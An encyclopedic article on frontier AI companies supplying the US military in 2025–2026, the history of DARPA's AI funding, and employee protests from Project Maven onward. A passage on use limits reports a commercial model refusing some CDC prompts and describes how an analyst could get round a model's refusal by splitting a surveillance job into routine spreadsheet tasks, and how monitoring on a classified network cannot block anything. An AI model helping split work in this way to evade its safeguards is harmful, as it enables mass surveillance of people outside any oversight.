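# Frontier AI Developers and Defense Work

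## The companies, the military customers and the terms used

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. Several American ones now supply those models to the US armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. But on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies whose AI it would run on its classified networks, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. A classified network is a government computer network that is cleared to carry secret information and has no link to the public internet.

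"The Pentagon" is the everyday name for the US Department of Defense. President Trump gave the department a second title, Department of War, by executive order in September 2025. Official documents now use the new title, although formally changing the name requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### The suppliers

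Four developers matter most to the American military. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, Anthropic makes Claude, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. All four products use large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then write text or code, or operate other software, when a user asks. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with all four companies, each worth up to $200 million.

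The May 2026 list is longer and covers a wider range of companies. The Pentagon's release describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies, but Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are included chiefly because they run cloud data centers, and NVIDIA's main business is chips. Reflection, a startup that NVIDIA backs, still had not publicly released a model two months later, when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask why the Pentagon had chosen it (Warren, 2026).

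Soldiers often use a model through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into military software. Palantir is the most important integrator. Its Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is the Pentagon's flagship software for command and control and for combining intelligence from many sources. Anthropic got onto classified networks before its rivals through a partnership with Palantir.

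The Pentagon has since dropped Anthropic as a supplier because the company would not remove two bans from its terms, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which lets the government exclude it. Under secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Courts have split on whether the Pentagon acted legally. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in September, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article in Adevărul that draws on Reuters.

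### The customers

The CDAO is the most visible buyer. The Pentagon set it up in December 2021 to speed the spread of data analysis and AI through the department. Since August 2025 its chief has reported to Michael, who oversees research and engineering and has led the negotiations with the companies. Its current head, Cameron Stanley, once ran Project Maven and later worked for Amazon Web Services, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, after the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't change any program or contract, but the office's website became thinner. Vincent found only two officials listed there, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who now directs the Maven Smart System.

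The office runs GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 and gives about three million military and civilian Pentagon staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. Gemini was the first model available. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026.

Besides the CDAO, users include the Joint Staff, which advises the president and the defense secretary, and the combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region such as the Pacific or a field such as cyberspace. In 2025 the CDAO gave both access to a range of models through an Army workspace. The intelligence agencies are customers in their own right, and they do not always act in line with the department. The National Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using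 Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 while the administration was trying to ban the company, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, maintains U.S. nuclear warheads and oversees the laboratories that design them. It was also an Anthropic customer, and it sent the company stop-work orders in the first week of March 2026.

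### What the models do

Much of the work is paperwork. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, called the department "the world's largest bureaucracy" and described staff formatting talking points and filling out rigid forms. A model that summarizes a long report or drafts a briefing saves time there as it would in an insurance company.

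Other uses are closer to operations. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), a public letter that Anthropic's chief executive published at the height of the dispute, lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the department's uses of Claude. The 2025 agreements called for prototypes across much the same range, from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decision-making, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Biddle obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages through a lawsuit.

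Coding and cyber work increasingly go to agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, described one that his team built with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. It cut a workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that another agent, for security staff at the football World Cup, cut the time to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

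A program leader picked these examples, and the department's own totals measure activity rather than the quality of the results. In May 2026 the department counted 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in five months. Four months later, an official with access to the portal contradicted the department's account, telling Vincent that they had no agents and no link to their inbox, and that they spent four hours on government systems doing work that took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. Access may differ from unit to unit, but in autumn 2026 there was still a wide gap between what the models could do and what a given officer could do with them.

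Less is publicly known about targeting than about other uses. The May release refers to helping "warfighter decision-making", and Warren interprets such statements as a sign that the department intends to use the models in choosing targets. In her letter, she asked whether the department already does so at any stage and how it checks the results.

### From the public cloud to Top Secret

A model as large as ChatGPT runs in a data center, so its security depends mostly on whose data center it is and who else is connected to it. The Pentagon grades cloud security by Impact Levels, which depend on how sensitive the data are. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, currently defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.

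| Impact Level | What it may hold | How Pentagon users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Data cleared for release, and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy requires agencies to protect | NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems; GenAI.mil works at this level | NIPRNet |
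| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network |
| "7" | Top Secret and other highly sensitive information | Separate networks, outside DISA's guide |

The term in the last row is in quotation marks because DISA's guide covers classifications only up to Secret, leaving anything higher to other rules, and Breaking Defense calls Impact Level 7 a "semi-official term".

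The requirements become much stricter between levels 5 and 6. At level 6, the whole infrastructure must be dedicated to the government and separate from the provider's other systems, and only a company under contract to a federal department may offer the service. In practice, a copy of the commercial service, including the model, is installed in an isolated data center, where the developer cannot reach it over the internet.

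A cloud service needs two approvals before a military office can use it. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) first assesses the service, rather than the company behind it, and grants a provisional authorization for a given level of data sensitivity. The office must then accept the risk for its own data and issue an authority to operate. An application that runs on another company's approved cloud inherits that cloud's security but still needs its own approval.

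Companies also need a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information, and their staff must pass background checks and get personal clearances before they can see any. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, which decided the company's suit in its favor, is the fullest public account of how one developer's models reach the military. It also describes how, before the Pentagon puts any new Claude model to operational use, it and the cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations.

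A company can hold one of these clearances without having a deal for the use of its model. Google's air-gapped cloud, which runs with no outside connection, gained its level 6 authorization in May 2025, yet Google was still negotiating over the use of Gemini in classified settings the following year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*. A company can also have an agreement before it has clearance. When the Pentagon announced its eight agreements in May 2026, some of the companies had yet to settle the details of their contracts, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them had authorization for the networks in question.

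### Four things that can stop a use

Even when a model is installed and the analyst using it has every clearance, whether it will do a particular job depends on the law, the contract, the model's own behavior and any outside monitoring. Public debate about military AI often fails to distinguish between these factors.

The law applies to everyone, but it is sparse. Warren notes that no statute prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The nearest rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which the department can revise. It requires that such weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

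A developer's usage policy sets written rules for how customers may use its models. A use limit, which the companies call a "red line", is one specific ban in such a policy or in a contract, and it can forbid something the law allows. The Pentagon wants its contracts to add no restrictions beyond the law. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. He told Anthropic the reason was that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic replied that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data, so "lawful" is too low a bar for surveillance.

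Developers train models to decline some requests, and a model may refuse a request even when the contract allows it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. OpenAI at first gave GenAI.mil the same ChatGPT that the public uses. Albergotti (2026) explained in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that this model could still refuse requests, although OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording. Military customers are therefore interested in government versions adapted for them. The Intercept (2026) obtained a document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the phrase is not in the contract they signed.

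Monitoring means that someone other than the user, or a program working for that person, checks what goes into and comes out of a model. On the commercial version of Claude, automatic safeguards look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a program that records risk scores for prompts. The program cannot block anything, and Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts.

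In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a military command has location records and browsing histories for 200,000 residents of an American county, which the Pentagon bought from commercial data brokers. The analyst asks a model to work out who each person is, whom they meet and which of them look suspicious.

The law might allow this. According to Amodei, the government can buy such records without a warrant. Other rules restrict what military intelligence may collect about Americans, so the analysis could still be unlawful, but a Pentagon lawyer would decide that first and a court much later, if ever.

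The answer would depend on the supplier's contract. Anthropic's terms for defense customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, and this looks like a clear case. OpenAI says its contracts also prohibit mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lawyers could argue about whether surveillance of one county is "mass", though. If a contract simply allowed any lawful use, the Pentagon lawyer's answer would settle the question.

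A commercial model might refuse a request this blunt. If the analyst removes the place names and splits the job into dozens of routine spreadsheet tasks, the model has little information about what the work is for. A government version that refuses less often might do the work in either form.

On a public cloud, a filter could flag the upload and the developer could suspend the account, but on a Secret network nobody at the developer would know about it. The California court described Anthropic's usage policy for defense work as "a purely contractual limit", one that the company has no technical means to enforce. Any warning about the county's records would have to come from a supervisor, auditor or colleague inside the government.

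### Main events, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | The Pentagon sets up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone footage |
| June 2018 | Google tells staff it will not renew its Project Maven contract |
| 2024 | US defense and intelligence agencies begin using Claude |
| May 2025 | Google's air-gapped cloud gains authorization for Secret data |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI win agreements worth up to $200 million each |
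| December 2025 | The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders an any-lawful-use clause into all contracts for AI services |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth declares the company a supply chain risk |
| 1 May 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for classified networks |
| 27 August 2026 | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic |
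| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil |
| 25 September 2026 | An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation of Anthropic |

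## Military funding of AI research, 1958 to the 2010s

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for most AI research in the United States from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The government set up ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The agency has no large laboratories of its own and pays universities and companies to try ideas that the armed services find too risky or too remote to fund themselves. Congress put "Defense" in front of the name in 1972, and the agency now goes by DARPA.

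The armed services funded AI before ARPA did. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, but the Air Force paid for almost all of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program. The Navy funded the laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt built his perceptrons, early neural networks and distant ancestors of today's language models. Little of this support was specific to AI. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s and paid, directly or indirectly, for most computing projects.

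### Licklider's office

In October 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider became the first head of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). He had worked on air defense, and he wanted computers that would respond immediately to their users and help them think. He told his superiors that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow a battle and give orders.

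Most of Licklider's early funding went to time-sharing, which lets many people use one large computer at the same time. Eight of the first nine organizations that IPTO funded in 1963 worked on something related to it (Kita 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*). AI researchers received money through these larger grants. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about a third of the $2.3 million a year for Project MAC, the main time-sharing project, went to AI, with few specific objectives attached.

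*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office chose its grantees. A director and a few program managers, most of them from the same circle of researchers they funded, could approve a proposal within weeks. They held no open competition and renewed the biggest grants every three years. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) received the most money, and ARPA asked them little about how they used it. Allen Newell of Carnegie recalled that once the grant arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with."

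This informality left room for conflicts of interest. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague, Robert Fano, develop the proposal for Project MAC, then apparently reviewed it alone before sending it to ARPA's director for approval. He later returned to MIT to run the project. Roland and Shiman found surprisingly little criticism of this, partly because most computer scientists thought ARPA had spent its money well.

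Concentrating the money in three laboratories may have done more harm. All three preferred programs that manipulated symbols by explicit logical rules, and their graduates taught much of the rest of the field. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, identifies seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The major textbooks of that era left out neural networks.

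Historians disagree about how much ARPA shaped the research. Paul Edwards argues that under ARPA's influence AI became part of a Cold War attempt to seal the United States inside a shield of advanced technology. The column on the 1970s in Communications of the ACM instead describes the field's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Newell's recollection supports the second view, at least for daily life in the laboratories in the 1960s. But it doesn't explain why ARPA kept funding the research, and Licklider's case for AI inside the Pentagon was a military one.

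### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the 1970s

During the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana came to think that the Pentagon was paying for research that belonged to civilian agencies. In 1969 he got a provision into the defense authorization act that denied funds to any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The provision's wording is narrower than the ban on basic research that Roland and Shiman describe, and its immediate effect was small.

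Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, how the Pentagon had applied the rule. According to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the Army, Navy and Air Force decided that 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects did not meet the rule. Only 220 of those had funding for 1970, totaling $8.8 million, about 2% of the research budget. The Navy ended a 14-year study of tooth decay, noting that most sailors don't serve for long. ARPA disqualified no projects, and its director told Congress that the agency had begun screening projects for military value two years before the law. The auditors were unconvinced and questioned a project worth nearly $9.6 million to build computer tools for behavioral scientists.

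Congress repealed the provision the next year, but the Pentagon kept the procedures it had adopted to comply. Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO at the time, remembered "considerable paperwork" and said that his office stressed possible impact over theory in its requests for AI money. The amendment mattered mostly as a warning to program managers, who now expected Congress to ask what the armed forces got for the money, and AI researchers had made large promises.

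Speech recognition research suffered from those expectations. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year of DARPA money for five years to a program called Speech Understanding Research, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could understand a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, lowered the target to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. Five years later Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers judged that the program had failed. The agency canceled the five-year follow-up program that Roberts had planned.

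George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer, ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He asked what was new about every proposal, how he would measure its success and what its "mid-term" exams would be. A delegation of AI researchers told him, as he remembered it, that his job was to give the money to good people and ask no questions. Heilmeier answered with an obscenity, and later said that they had wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". IPTO's total budget stayed flat during his tenure, but the share spent on basic research fell to about 40%, from about 60% at the start of the decade.

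Membership of the main professional group for AI researchers nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to about 3,500, according to Communications of the ACM, in a period that many accounts call the first "AI winter". Membership measures interest rather than money, so MIT or Stanford may still have faced real hardship. But the growth suggests that by the late 1970s the field had expanded well beyond the few laboratories that depended on DARPA.

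### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in 1983. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the new program, promised a generation of "machine intelligence technology" for critical problems in defense. Robert Kahn, then head of IPTO, pictured the program as a pyramid. Better chips would allow faster computers, which would run better AI software, which would produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, promoted the plan to Congress as part of President Reagan's military buildup and as an answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers.

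Researchers no longer had the freedom that Newell had enjoyed. Each service got a demonstration project. The Air Force was to get a "pilot's associate" to help in the cockpit, the Army a self-driving vehicle, and the Navy a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the program. About 60% of it went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defense companies.

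Strategic Computing did not change how much AI research depended on the Pentagon. Defense agencies provided 84% of federal AI funding in both 1984 and 1988, according to National Research Council figures that combine basic and applied research.

| Source of federal money for AI research | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $78 million | $179 million | $187 million |
| Other defense agencies | $11 million | $39 million | $42 million |
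| Civilian agencies | $17 million | $35 million | $45 million |
| Total | $106 million | $252 million | $274 million |

Some computer scientists did not want military funding. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California was known as a place to do computing research without DARPA money, and in 1981 several people there started a mailing list about the danger of nuclear war. The list grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on the Air Force's air defense computers. He and Kahn had also written part of the winning bid to build ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

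In 1984 Ornstein and two colleagues, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, attacked Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), they argued that programmers can't foresee every situation a system will meet, so an AI system may act wrongly when something unexpected happens, as it often does in war. They thought more computing power wouldn't remove the problem, and concluded that nobody should let such systems make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

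Some CPSR members wanted to say that building computers for nuclear war was wrong, while others, Smith above all, wanted to argue only from what the technology couldn't do. A general or a senator could accept the technical argument without sharing CPSR's politics, but unlike the moral one, it would lose force as the machines improved. Many colleagues, including some at Xerox, supported the program anyway because they expected it to transform computer science. CPSR reached 3,100 paying members at the end of the 1980s, then shrank as the Cold War ended and its attention moved to privacy and civil liberties online.

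CPSR didn't stop Strategic Computing, but the program fell short of its own targets. Work on speech went well, but contractors struggled to meet the milestones of the big demonstrations, and DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. The market for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from human specialists, collapsed around the same time because companies found they had to hire new experts to maintain them. DARPA moved its computing money toward faster machines for numerical work such as weather modeling. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but credit it with some remarkable technical successes. In the AI winter that followed, DARPA's annual budget for information sciences, which included its basic research on AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

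### What the money returned

The clearest military return came in the buildup to the 1991 Gulf War, when American planners used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the movement of troops and supplies to the Middle East. DART used AI planning methods that DARPA had supported for years. The agency later said that DART had repaid everything it had spent on AI in three decades. That estimate comes from the program's sponsor and concerns logistics, where savings are easy to claim. DART also fell far short of the goals in the 1983 plan. It helped staff officers make and revise timetables, but the officers stayed in charge of them.

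Civilian products also came from the research, usually much later. James and Janet Baker developed a statistical approach to speech recognition as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, during the speech program that DARPA judged a failure. Their system calculated which words were likely to follow one another and matched them to the sounds, without trying to understand the sentence. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which won a series of DARPA contracts starting in 1986 and released a dictation program for ordinary personal computers in 1997.

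Siri grew out of military-funded research. In 2003 DARPA began funding CALO, a project led by the research institute SRI International to build an office assistant that would learn from its user. SRI spun off a company called Siri in 2007, Apple bought it in 2010, and the assistant appeared on the iPhone a year later.

DARPA tried prizes instead of contracts for driverless cars. In the first Grand Challenge, a race across the Mojave Desert in 2004, no vehicle got farther than about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year, and a Stanford team won. Carnegie Mellon, whose work on self-driving vehicles went back to the Strategic Computing program, won a race through mock city streets in 2007. Google hired leading members of both teams when it started its own driverless-car project in 2009.

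In each of these civilian cases, DARPA funded the work during the years when it had no buyer, and a company then made the product. The Pentagon gained a stronger industry but not control of the technology.

### How companies overtook the Pentagon

Federal money covered about two-thirds of American spending on computer-related research in the 1950s, half in 1965 and only 15% by 1979, according to Roland and Shiman. AI research depended on government money for longer because it produced little that could be sold. Companies could fund database research from database sales, but for decades an AI laboratory could offer a sponsor little except the hope of a breakthrough.

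AI research no longer needed long-term government funding once deep learning became commercially useful in the 2010s. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers had continued to work on the approach since the 1980s, often under other labels such as pattern recognition. It suited the internet companies, which had the data and the computers, and which could immediately use better image recognition, translation and advertising across products with hundreds of millions of users.

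In 2018, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $21 billion on research and development, about seven times the whole budget of DARPA, the agency that had once paid for most AI research. DARPA's budget that year was about $3 billion and covered everything from missiles to biology. The comparison is rough because neither figure is for AI alone and DARPA accounts for only part of the Pentagon's research spending.

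The Pentagon became one fairly small customer among many. When Google joined Project Maven, it earned nearly all its money elsewhere and could afford to lose the contract, which gave its employees leverage that DARPA's grantees had never had.

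## Employee protest, from Project Maven to 2026

Since 2018, employees of large technology companies have used petitions, resignations, sit-ins and a union drive to try to end their employers' military work. They have no formal say over contracts, so they try to make a contract more trouble than it is worth. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher said in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that staff leverage had never been very direct and came from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". A company may lose people who are hard to replace, get bad publicity, or have work stall. Google gave up Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018. Most later campaigns failed, including one at Google in 2026.

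### Project Maven

Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, created Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in a memo of 26 April 2017. He wanted a first report within five days and new technology added to working military programs in 90-day sprints, according to Breaking Defense (2017). He wrote that the Pentagon had taken only tentative steps in AI and had to "do much more, and move much faster".

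The immediate problem was the volume of drone video. Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of it. Much of the analysts' work consisted of watching a screen, counting cars or people, and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

Project Maven's software was meant to take over the work of counting objects in footage. People first labeled the objects in more than 150,000 images, which the team used to train neural networks to find objects in new footage and sort them into as many as 38 categories. Analysts tried early versions while the labeling continued and told the developers what did not work. In early December 2017, a little over six months after the project started, analysts began using the software on missions against the Islamic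 State. The project cost about $70 million.

AI experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a problem where nobody's life depended on the answer. Allen, who admired the project, saw that the stakes would rise. He wrote that little is at stake when software counts cars, but that the military can also use drone footage to decide whether a person is taking part in the fighting and may therefore be attacked.

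Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor, without announcing it, under a contract estimated at around $9 million. It supplied programming tools from TensorFlow, its free software for building machine learning systems, to help detect objects in unclassified images. In early 2018, information about the project appeared on an internal mailing list. Some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised questions about machine learning that the company needed to face. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, made the dispute public in March. Google told them that the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The Pentagon would not say which companies worked on Maven. According to C4ISRNET (2018), the argument soon widened to whether technology companies should build algorithms for war.

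In April employees sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy renouncing the use of Google's technology in warfare, according to *Reports: Google won't renew Pentagon contract to use AI* (2018). Sources usually put the number of signatures at 4,000, as in a summary by Best Practice AI, a website about uses of AI, but news reports from the time mostly say "thousands".

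By the middle of May some employees had gone further and resigned, as Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. Kan, in *Google to End Involvement in Pentagon AI Project*, put the number at about a dozen. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would finish its 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it. She made no promise to turn down other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). A few days later Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons.

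Palantir took over the work, and Maven's budget grew to $221 million in the 2020 fiscal year. The protest did not keep machine learning out of drone warfare, but the signers had asked only for a change in what Google itself would do, and they got most of it for almost seven years. After Maven, Google was wary of defense projects in general, which was more than Greene had promised.

### The same tactic at Amazon and Microsoft

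In June 2018, Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking the company to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to police forces and to stop hosting Palantir, which worked for the immigration authorities. One of the organizers later said that 450 people had signed. Bezos did not change the company's policy, and that October he publicly defended working with the Pentagon. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020, during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. By then the company faced pressure from customers, politicians and protesters as well as staff.

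Microsoft employees published an anonymous letter in October 2018 asking the company not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft won the contract, but the Pentagon later canceled it. In February 2019 another group objected to a $479 million Army contract to adapt HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented reality headset, for combat. The headsets were closer to a weapon than Maven was, since the Army wanted them to make soldiers more lethal. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. The company had already offered to move people who objected to military projects onto other work.

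That offer made organizing harder, because employees who could avoid the work had less reason to quit over it. Microsoft and Amazon also told their staff plainly that they meant to supply the armed forces. Google had called Maven a small pilot project and said it was still working out its policy, so it could withdraw without contradicting its public statements.

### How many AI workers object

Signatures show how many people object strongly enough to sign a letter, but not what everyone else thinks. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. About three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and about a quarter felt negative. Respondents were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses.

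Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences about a wider set of issues. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to other military uses, and least opposed to logistics. The two surveys are fairly consistent, and most AI workers seem to have objected to particular uses rather than to the military as a customer.

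This helps explain why protest grows when nobody can say what a model will be used for. Google employees signed the letter against Maven partly because they did not trust the company's assurance that the software was only for non-offensive uses. An any-lawful-use clause gives employees even less assurance about how a model will be used. But both surveys predate ChatGPT, and 160 people is a small sample, so neither is good evidence of opinion inside OpenAI or DeepMind in 2026.

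### Project Nimbus and the first DeepMind letter

Google's next long dispute with its staff was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon sell cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military. Workers at both companies began a campaign against it in October 2021. They had less room to win concessions than the Maven signers, because the contract apparently forbids the companies to deny service to any part of the Israeli government. Even managers who sympathized with the campaign could have conceded little without breaking the contract.

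In April 2024 protesters staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google said they had disrupted their colleagues' work. It fired 28 people, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Occupying an office is a bigger step than signing a petition, which may partly explain the difference from 2018. The dismissals also showed other Google employees that they could now lose their jobs for protesting.

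A month later, nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked Google to drop its contracts with military organizations, in a letter first reported by TIME. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they had secured a promise that its technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes, but Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's models to governments and armed forces. The employees wanted DeepMind's leaders to cut off military users and set up an internal body to prevent such use in future. They wrote that their objection was not about any particular conflict.

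The signers made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. Four employees said months later that they had received no meaningful response. Google said publicly that it followed its AI Principles and that the Israeli contract was not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Less than a year later, in February 2025, it removed the pledge on weapons from those principles.

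### The protests of 2026

In late February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its two use limits, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits. In March, employees of both companies backed Anthropic's lawsuit in an amicus brief, a filing in which outsiders to a case try to influence the court. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. Staff of rival companies were trying to coordinate because each company could justify accepting the Pentagon's terms by pointing to the others.

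OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, shortly after the joint letter and before the court brief. Its employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. This is the clearest concession that any protest won in 2026, though OpenAI kept the contract. Because customers protested too, it is hard to say how much of the concession was due to employees.

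Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, was one of the main organizers at Google. He first opposed Google's cloud sales to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people that January, and then turned to the Pentagon negotiations. He wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and an oversight system and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to his policy staff. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that junior employees gave it a first review but the senior staff never replied.

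Turner also organized a petition asking Dean to fight the deal, which over 250 DeepMind employees signed, according to his newsletter post *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He wanted Dean to threaten to leave as well as speak out, because Dean had built so much of Google's technology that losing him would be a disaster for the company. Turner sought support outside Google too. At a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, members voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, to support a statement backing Anthropic, but the leaders never held the formal poll they had promised.

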